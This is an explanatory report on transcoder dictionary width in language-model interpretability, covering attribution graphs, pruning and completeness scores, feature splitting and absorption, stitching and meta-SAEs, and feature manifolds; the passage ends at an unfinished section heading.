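# Transcoder Dictionary Width, Feature Splitting and the Detail of Traced Circuits

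## Background: transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates one component of a language model using units, called features, that people can usually interpret. The full set of features is a dictionary, and the number of features in it is the dictionary's width. Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model got from a particular prompt to the word it produced next. They choose the width when they train a transcoder, and published choices range from about 32,000 features for a single layer to 30 million across all the layers of a model. A wider dictionary tends to replace one broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting, so a computation that takes up one node in a small dictionary's graph may take up several in a large one's.

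The language models in this report are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector called an embedding, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

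### Why features instead of neurons

The neurons of an MLP, its hidden units, are hard to use as the parts of a diagram because many are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron fires on a range of unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which set out the attribution-graph method in its current form, gives superposition as a likely reason. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source library for the method, adds that neuron activations are often non-zero, which makes it hard to tell when a neuron is really "on".

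More recent work has weakened this argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B ("The parents … are"). About 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, with every other neuron set to its average value. The study used the hidden units inside the MLP, rather than the MLP's output vector as in earlier comparisons, and a better method for scoring their importance. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that about half of the active features in late layers were close copies of single neurons.

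Learned features still capture narrow concepts better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect 1,500 specific two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. On a different test, however, a sparse set of neurons with a small trained correction reproduced the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did. The case for features is therefore strongest for fine distinctions, and how fine these are depends on the dictionary's width.

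### Autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

The oldest of the dictionaries in use here is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes a vector $h$ of activations from some point in the model, describes it with a short list of active features, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The function $f$ prevents negative activations; a common choice is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Every feature has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which determines what the feature contributes to $\hat h$ when active. The width of the dictionary is the length of $z$, often 32 times the length of $h$ or more. Training minimises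 the gap between $h$ and $\hat h$ while keeping the number of active features low. Researchers report the average number of active features per token as L0.

An SAE describes a model's state at one point, which is less helpful for tracing how one state leads to the next. An SAE feature before an MLP connects to one after it through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that drives a later feature on one prompt. Measuring the connection on that prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also drive the later feature, or whether the later feature is inactive on some other prompts where the Polish surname feature is active.

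Their remedy keeps the SAE's form and changes its target. A per-layer transcoder takes the input $x$ of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's *output*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction. The first term measures how far this prediction is from the real output, and the second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Because the transcoder replaces the whole MLP, the path between features no longer passes through the nonlinear neurons. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is then the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, times a fixed weight, the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector.

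Transcoder features seem to be about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each type from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, goes one step further. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the notation of Ameisen and colleagues, with $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output there, the encoder and decoder are

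$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it clears a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The sum means that features from every layer up to $\ell$ help to rebuild the output at $\ell$, each through a separate decoder for that layer. Training covers all $L$ layers at once and minimises

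$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c \,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of features per layer and $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ strings together all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. The first sum is reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The hyperbolic tangent levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strongly active pays almost nothing extra for being more so, and the penalty comes close to counting active features. Multiplying by the decoder's length closes a loophole: without it, training could shrink every activation and lengthen every decoder to match.

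Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features write to many layers to shorten paths in the attribution graph, since models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The drawback is that the CLT's causal structure then differs from that of the model it imitates.

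Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Counted across all layers, the CLTs had 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

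### From a trained transcoder to a graph

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by a trained CLT's reconstruction. It is a fairly rough copy. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest CLT gave the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers give later layers unfamiliar inputs, which lead to larger errors.

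Researchers build a separate local replacement model for each prompt they study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the procedure. Researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and normalisation statistics (the factors by which each layer rescales its input). They hold both fixed in the local replacement model and add a correction at each layer equal to what the transcoder failed to reconstruct there. The local replacement model's activations and outputs then match the original's exactly.

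That exact match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the corrections guarantee it. Two systems can produce the same output on one input through different mechanisms, and they may respond differently when perturbed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is exact at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. They therefore check graphs by switching off a feature in the original model and measuring the effects downstream. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another according to the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. That is good for a method with this many approximations, but many individual connections could still be wrong.

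What the frozen quantities buy is linearity. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation threshold, so the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. The attribution graph is a drawing of those sums. It has four kinds of node:

- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- feature nodes, one for each feature active at each position (a feature active on two tokens gives two nodes);
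- error nodes, which stand for the part of an MLP output that the transcoder missed at a given layer and position;
- output nodes, one for each candidate next token under study.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. Something in the model influenced the output, but the dictionary provides no way to trace where it came from.

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

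$$e_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight between the two. To get $w_{s \to t}$, one follows every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, both straight up the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads, and adds up the results. The weights of all edges into a feature then sum to its preactivation, the value it has before the threshold applies. Since attention is frozen, the graph records what information attention moved between positions and leaves out why it moved it. For some prompts that is the most interesting part.

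### Logit influence and pruning

A raw attribution graph is too large to inspect, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the nodes need to be ranked. Direct edges to the output are a poor guide for ranking because a node can strongly affect the output through intermediate nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues start by taking the absolute value of every edge weight. They then rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The result is a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source, whose entries give the share of a node's direct input that comes from each source. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the strengths of two-step paths, $A^3$ those of three-step paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives the total influence of each node on each other node:

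$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends because edges only run forward through the network, so every path has finite length. A node's logit influence is its entry in the output node's row of $B$. With several output nodes, it is the average of the node's entries in their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

In an invented graph with four nodes, a token $E$ has an edge of weight 3 to a feature $F$, and an error node $R$ has an edge of weight −1 to $F$. The logit receives an edge of weight 4 from $F$ and one of weight 1 directly from $E$. After we take absolute values and rescale each node's inputs to sum to 1, $F$ gets 0.75 of its input from $E$ and 0.25 from $R$, and the logit gets 0.8 from $F$ and 0.2 from $E$. The influence of $F$ is then 0.8, the influence of $E$ is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, and the influence of $R$ is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Influence is thus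 the share of all weighted paths into the output that pass through a node or start there. Nodes on the same path each get full credit, so the scores for a whole graph add up to more than 1. Because the rescaling drops signs, influence measures the size of a node's contribution regardless of its direction.

The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by these influence scores and keeps the highest-ranked nodes until their scores add up to a threshold, by default 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that make up 98% of the total edge score. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary, picked by hand to keep the graph readable. The worked example by Hanna and colleagues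 uses 95% for edges.

The pruning threshold affects the graph considerably. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four thresholds. The completeness score in the last column measures how much of the important input the graph still accounts for.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
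| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph's node count means little without the threshold that produced it, so comparing node counts between graphs from dictionaries of different widths can mislead without accounting for the thresholds.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores summarise how much of a computation the features explain and how much falls to error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes both. The completeness score is the average fraction of each node's incoming edges that come from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the fraction of weighted paths from the prompt's tokens to the output that pass only through features. Error nodes have no inputs, so any path that includes one must begin there. The replacement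 score therefore equals the tokens' share of the combined influence of tokens and error nodes, which is how Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compute it in a joint replication report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others.

In the invented graph, the replacement score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80. In the completeness score, the logit has weight 1 and all of its input is clean, while $F$ has weight 0.8 and three quarters of its input is clean. The completeness score is therefore (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8), or about 0.89.

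Completeness gives partial credit when only some inputs are error-free, while the replacement score counts a path only if there is no error anywhere upstream. Long chains therefore reduce the replacement score most. If every node on a chain drew 80% of its input from error-free sources, 64% of the weight would remain after two steps and only 41% after four. This probably explains much of the gap between the CLT and per-layer transcoders on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". With 10 million features across all layers in each case, the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37, although their completeness scores were nearly equal at 0.80 and 0.78.

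Both scores can also be computed for pruned graphs by moving the influence of deleted nodes to the error nodes. On Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring these graphs, only the features that the user has grouped into a hand-picked subgraph count toward its scores, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Arora and colleagues use "completeness" for a different quantity, which measures what the model can still do after the circuit is removed, so lower is better.

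### Three features for one word

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the attribution graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the first letter of that word, and these feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

The box for "Digital" in the published diagram contains three separate features, all active on that one token. They respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but all three have positive edges to the same downstream nodes. Their differences are irrelevant for this prompt because only the word's first letter, D, matters. Ameisen and colleagues therefore grouped them by hand into a supernode, a set of nodes that the analyst treats as one unit because they play the same role on the prompt.

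The number of "Digital" features, three, depends on the dictionary as well as the model. A narrower dictionary might have had one feature for the word, and a wider one might have had eight, each with its own node and share of the edges. The raw graphs would look quite different. If someone grouped the "Digital" features in each graph, would they find the same circuit every time, with the same groups, connections between groups, and effect on "DAG" when the "Digital" group is switched off?

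## How a larger dictionary splits features

A dictionary is trained to minimize a loss made up of reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Several specific features often lower this loss more than one general feature can, if the dictionary has room for them. This is the main reason a wider dictionary might have eight features for "Digital" when a narrower one has three.

### Why splitting lowers the loss

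Suppose that a model's activation vector for the word "digital" is the sum of a shared vector $p$ and one of $k$ detail vectors, $d_1$ to $d_k$, and that the context determines which detail vector is added. One might be added in product descriptions and another in company names. For simplicity, assume that all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

Two dictionaries can reconstruct these activations perfectly. The first has $k+1$ features, one for $p$ and one for each detail, and two of them are active on every input. The second has $k$ features, one for each combination $p + d_i$, and only one is active at a time. The second dictionary has no feature for "digital" in general, but its loss is lower because it has the same error and a smaller sparsity penalty.

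A narrower dictionary might have only $g$ features for this word, too few to cover every combination. It can still get by with one active feature per input if each feature covers a group of details, with a decoder vector equal to $p$ plus the average of the group. When the details are equally common, the average squared error is $1 - g/k$. With four details, the options include:

| Features for the word | What the decoder vectors contain | Active per input | Average squared error |
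|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p$ plus the average of all four details | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | $p$ plus the average of two details | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | $p$ plus one detail | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | $p$ and each detail separately | 2 | 0 |

Going from one feature to four removes the error without adding any active features. A fifth feature could represent $p$ separately, but this would double the number of active features without improving anything.

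Combining $p$ and $d_i$ lowers the loss under each of three penalties, but the size of the saving differs. A penalty that counts active features falls from 2 to 1. A penalty that adds up each activation multiplied by the length of its feature's decoder vector falls from 2 to about 1.41, the length of $p + d_i$. The tanh penalty for CLTs gives a proportional saving between these two.

Width matters more when several properties vary independently. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active on every input. A dictionary with nine can have one for each pair, such as "blue square", with only one active. The network is the same in both cases, and colour and shape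 may be unrelated in the data, but the larger dictionary has room for the sparser solution. The number of combinations grows quickly. Three properties with ten values each would take 30 features to cover separately and 1,000 to cover as combinations.

### Finer features and new concepts

The features that a larger dictionary adds can do three different things:

- In an exclusive split, several finer features replace a broad one, and only one of them is active on a given token.
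- In an overlapping split, several of the finer features are active on the same token.
- Other added features represent concepts that the smaller dictionary lacked altogether.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of exclusive features in an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One feature is active on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L", and no token can start with both.

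They detected such cases by training a simple classifier to recognise a first letter from the $k$ most useful features, then increasing $k$ by one. If the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, rose by a threshold of 0.03, they counted the added feature as part of a split. The score for "L" rose sharply from one feature to two, while the score for "N" stayed about the same. This test finds several features for one concept within a single dictionary, so it doesn't directly show what a smaller dictionary would have had in their place.

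The three "Digital" features in the "DAG" graph are all active on the same token. If a smaller dictionary had a single feature in their place, the split would be overlapping. Overlap increases the sparsity penalty, so it doesn't occur in the simple example with $p$ and $d_i$. It becomes useful when a token has several details at once or the strength of a detail varies, because one feature with a fixed decoder vector can't match every case.

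The best early evidence that larger dictionaries represent new concepts came from very large ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. An online summary, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, gives their sizes as 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all for the residual stream at the middle layer. Leask and colleagues note that a larger dictionary had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. Concepts that were more common in the data were also more likely to have their own features.

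*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains this order with a simple model. If each concept is either present or absent and one feature is enough to represent it, the next feature should represent the most common concept still missing from the dictionary. A dictionary with $N$ features then covers the $N$ most common concepts and splits none of them.

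Splitting changes this, because finer features for common concepts compete with first features for rare ones. In the example above, each additional feature for "digital" lowers the error by $1/k$ on inputs that contain the word. If the word made up one token in 1,000 and had ten details ($k = 10$), each split would reduce the average error by 1/10,000. A feature for a new concept that appears once in 20,000 tokens would reduce it by at most half as much. A larger dictionary may therefore split a common concept many times before it has any feature for a rare one.

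### One model at several widths

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named this phenomenon feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs of different widths on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. Their clearest example involves base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

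The three features in the middle dictionary together cover roughly the same tokens as the single feature in the small one. One responds mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that the strings that activate it most strongly decode to readable text. The split between letters and digits is nearly exclusive, but whether a string decodes to readable text is a separate property, so the third feature could well overlap with the other two.

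At least one of these distinctions affects the model's predictions. The tokeniser usually merges two adjacent digits in base64 into one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. The digit feature therefore supports digits as the next token much less than the letter feature does. A single feature covering both cases would have to average the two predictions.

The same thing happened with features for "the" in technical writing. The 512-feature dictionary had a general one for mathematical prose, which raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "remainder". The 16,384-feature dictionary had a version for machine learning, which raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues traced such families by comparing the activations of features from different dictionaries and linking those with a similarity above about 0.4. Some features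 split, and some of the resulting pieces merged with pieces of other features, so the links did not form a tree in which each broad feature divides into its own set of finer ones.

That makes it harder to match two dictionaries by assigning each fine feature one broad parent. Dictionaries may also differ for reasons other than width. When Bricken and colleagues compared two 4,096-feature dictionaries from models that differed only in their random seeds, the median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its closest counterpart was 0.72. Some of the mismatch may arise because the two dictionaries split the same concepts differently.

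### Absorption

After a clean split, each finer feature fires on a clearly defined set of cases. In feature absorption, a general feature remains but stops firing on cases where a more specific feature now fires instead.

Let $p$ now stand for "starts with S" and $d$ for whatever else is distinctive about the word "short". The activation for "short" is then $p + d$, while the activations for other S-words contain $p$ but not $d$. A dictionary with separate features for $p$ and $d$ needs two active features for "short". If the "short" feature writes $p + d$ instead, one active feature is enough, but the "starts with S" feature must be inactive on this word, or the reconstruction would contain $p$ twice.

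Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the loss. They describe the degree of absorption by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and use these vectors:

$$\text{encoders: } p - \delta d,\;\; d \qquad\qquad \text{decoders: } p,\;\; d + \delta p$$

For the input $p$, the general feature has activation 1 and the specific one 0. For the input $p + d$, the general feature has activation $1 - \delta$ and the specific one 1. The reconstruction is then $(1-\delta)p + (d + \delta p) = p + d$, which is exact for every $\delta$. But the activations add up to $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest when $\delta = 1$ and the general feature is off.

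The proof assumes a penalty on activations without weighting them by the length of their decoder vectors. With that weighting, the penalty on an input of $p + d$ becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. This still falls continuously from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so full absorption remains the best solution in this family.

Chanin and colleagues got the same result with artificial data. They generated activations from four concepts and trained an SAE with four features on them. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one concept occurred only with another, the feature for the more general concept stopped firing when both occurred, and the specific feature's decoder included both concepts' directions.

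Absorption became partial when the researchers let the general concept vary in strength. On a shared case, the general feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and the specific feature fired at 1.27. The weak activation is a correction, because the specific feature can't adjust its share of the general concept separately. An overlapping split, in which both features are active, can arise this way.

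The "short" example comes from an SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Its "starts with S" feature has an F1 score of 0.81 but does not activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A feature for variants of "short" activates instead. This feature's decoder vector has only about a fifth of the cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction that the "starts with S" feature has, but its activation is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of first-letter information.

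Switching off the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching it off had little effect. This is strong evidence that information about the first letter passed through a feature that seems to represent only one word.

Chanin and colleagues then measured how often this happens. They looked for tokens that a separately trained classifier labels correctly but that activate none of the first-letter features. They counted a case as absorption if a different feature, aligned with the classifier's direction, had a much larger effect on the answer than any other feature. All the language-model SAEs they tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, which had about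 16,000 or 65,000 features per layer, absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token.

These rates are probably too low, because the test misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several features. But spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, because every occurrence of "short" starts with S, and looser relationships should cause less absorption. In an artificial test where the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature still fired at 0.67 when both were present.

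A general feature can keep its label in a wider dictionary while firing on fewer tokens, which complicates comparisons across widths. Changing the width or the number of active features doesn't remove this problem, and this is one reason for interest in nested dictionaries.

### Stitching dictionaries together

The evidence from Bricken and colleagues consists mostly of examples. Leask and colleagues set out to compare whole dictionaries, and their study is the most direct examination of what changes with width in an SAE. They used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and two from Gemma Scope with 16,384 and 32,768 features. All eight GPT-2 dictionaries had the same sparsity setting. Five of them show the trend:

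| Features at this layer | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the width grows 128-fold and the error falls by 58%, while L0 grows by only a quarter. Almost all of the growth in L0 occurs by 3,072 features. Beyond that width, about the same number of features are active on each token, though the dictionary is much larger. Exclusive splits would have this effect, and so would features for rare concepts. Overlapping splits may still be common, but something must offset the extra activity they cause.

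To tell finer versions of existing features from new ones, Leask and colleagues added features ("latents" in their paper) from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. The reconstruction improves if the added feature supplies missing information, and gets worse if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the stitched SAE then counts it twice.

Testing every combination would have taken too long, so each feature in the larger SAE was classified by the highest cosine similarity between its decoder vector and any decoder vector in the smaller SAE. Features whose similarity fell below a threshold counted as novel latents, and the rest as reconstruction latents. The threshold, chosen after looking at the data, was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. This classification predicted the effect on the reconstruction reasonably well but not perfectly.

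Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smaller SAE, which had 768. One of them represents the phrase "make sure", for which the nearest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE had therefore missed some information entirely, as well as lumping some concepts together.

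Reconstruction latents have to replace features in the smaller SAE instead of being added to them. Leask and colleagues linked each reconstruction latent to every sufficiently similar feature in the smaller SAE, then swapped one whole linked group at a time. By adding the novel features and swapping these groups, they moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288. On average, both additions and swaps reduced the error. Additions raised the number of active features, while swaps lowered it, as one would expect if the larger SAE represents the same information more sparsely.

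Some groups contained one broad feature and two narrower replacements, which is ordinary splitting. In others, one feature from the larger SAE was similar to several features in the smaller one. Such features seem to combine things that the smaller dictionary represented separately, like the "blue square" in the example.

### Breaking features down again

If large dictionaries contain combinations of simpler features, it should be possible to decompose them. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 units on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 dictionary. It represented each vector as a sum of about four units on average. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with "E".

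To check whether these breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of one feature's units and asked it to pick that feature's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The units also closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size (3,072 features). When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's decoder vectors with the closest ones from ordinary SAEs and retrained the encoder, it performed only slightly worse. Features in a large dictionary are therefore combinations of features in a small one to a considerable extent.

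But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors. The rest could be noise, parts that a larger meta-SAE would find, or information specific to a concept, such as Einstein, that can't be broken into more general parts. The result shows that many features have meaningful parts, but not that those parts describe the features completely.

Researchers disagree about what splitting reveals. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would arrive at an ideal set of features, and that smaller ones give a coarse summary of it. Leask and colleagues think larger SAEs are unlikely to arrive at one right set, because the sparsity penalty can make an SAE combine parts that the model treats independently. They conclude that no single width gives a unique, complete and indivisible set of features. They call the choice of dictionary size "subjective"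 and advise researchers to try several sizes on the task at hand.

The evidence does not favour one view for every feature. The separate predictions for digits and letters in base64 support Bricken and colleagues, because the finer features correspond to a difference in what the model does. "Blue square" would support Leask and colleagues if the model did nothing with blue squares beyond what it does with blue things and with squares. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at a feature's effects, because a good reconstruction score can't distinguish them. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an SAE can do well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several.

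### Concepts that form a continuum

The argument so far depends on a concept having a definite list of details. Dates, colours and temperatures have no such list, since there is always another value between any two. Models often represent such concepts as smooth curves or surfaces in activation space, called feature manifolds. A dictionary can cover a manifold with many features, each for a small stretch of it. A wider dictionary might then use more features to cover the same manifold without representing anything new.

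Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the effect on points around a circle. Two coordinates are enough to specify any such point, but the SAE's loss kept falling as they added features, up to several dozen. With more features, each point lies closer to some decoder vector, and fewer features need to be active at once.

They then worked out how an ideal dictionary would divide its features between manifolds and rarer concepts. In their model, the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss from a concept with $n$ features is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that extra tiles keep helping for a long time. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to the dictionary's width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, this number grows only as

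$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide covers only about five times as many concepts. The effect was more extreme in a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold. About 97 million of the 100 million features went to that manifold, and the dictionary covered only 3 million concepts.

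Nobody knows the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a language model, so it is unclear whether this happens in real SAEs. Michaud and colleagues measured $\beta$ at roughly 0.05 for artificial data on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to cause concern. But when they also let the points vary in distance from the centre, the gains stopped at about two features per dimension. They consider this case more realistic, since concepts in real models vary in intensity, and call it probably the strongest argument against the worry.

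They also looked for near-duplicate decoder vectors in Gemma Scope SAEs, since heavy tiling should produce many of them, but found few. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the dictionary they examined more closely, these neighbours never fired.

More recent work found tiling in a language model, though on a much smaller scale than in the worst-case simulation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries 8 and 16 times as wide as the activation vectors. They measured how well manifolds such as days of the week or years could be reconstructed from increasing numbers of features. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features passed the number of dimensions in the manifold. If the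 SAE had represented the manifold compactly, a fixed group of about as many features as dimensions would have been enough.

For example, most of the SAEs had some year features for the last digit, which are active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. A year such as 1987 would therefore activate features of both kinds, along with neighbours whose ranges overlap. Bhalla and colleagues call this mixture of local and partly redundant features dilution. Their artificial experiments linked dilution to the number of active features allowed per input and kept the width fixed, so they don't show that widening a dictionary makes it worse.

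They also found that features for the same manifold need not have similar decoder vectors. Cosine similarity did not correctly group the features for colours, days and temperatures, but statistics about which features fire together did. This complicates the stitching results, because a feature that covers a new stretch of a manifold could improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction while having low cosine similarity to all of that SAE's features. It would then count as novel even if the smaller dictionary already had features for the same concept. The 43% is therefore better read as the share of features that add information than as the share that represent new concepts.

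### From SAEs to transcoders

The absorption rates, the share of novel features and the meta-SAE results all come from SAEs, and none of these studies repeated its measurements on a transcoder. There is less direct evidence for transcoders. It includes an experiment on CLTs with the word "during" and graphs, such as the one for "DAG", that show several related features at a single width.

The reasoning behind the SAE results partly carries over to transcoders. A transcoder's loss has the same two parts as an SAE's, so it favors fewer active features in the same way. The absorption proof also works for a transcoder if its decoder vectors represent what the MLP adds to the residual stream rather than parts of the input.

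However, the change of training target should affect which features split. Splitting a feature helps an SAE whenever the finer distinction affects the activations, but it helps a transcoder only if the distinction affects the MLP's output. If an MLP layer responded identically to "digital" in every context, one feature would predict that response perfectly, and splitting it would not improve a per-layer transcoder's predictions, however wide the dictionary. A CLT also has to predict the outputs of later layers, so a distinction that affects only those outputs could still produce a split.

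Features for combinations may also be more useful in a transcoder than in an SAE. An SAE can rebuild the activation for a blue square from a feature for blue and a feature for square if the activation is the sum of the two. But an MLP is nonlinear, so its output for a blue square may not be the sum of a contribution for blue and one for square. Separate color and shape features would then leave an error that a "blue square" feature could remove. These expectations follow from the form of the loss, and testing them would require transcoders that differ only in width, trained on the same layers of the same model.

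## What width does to the number of nodes

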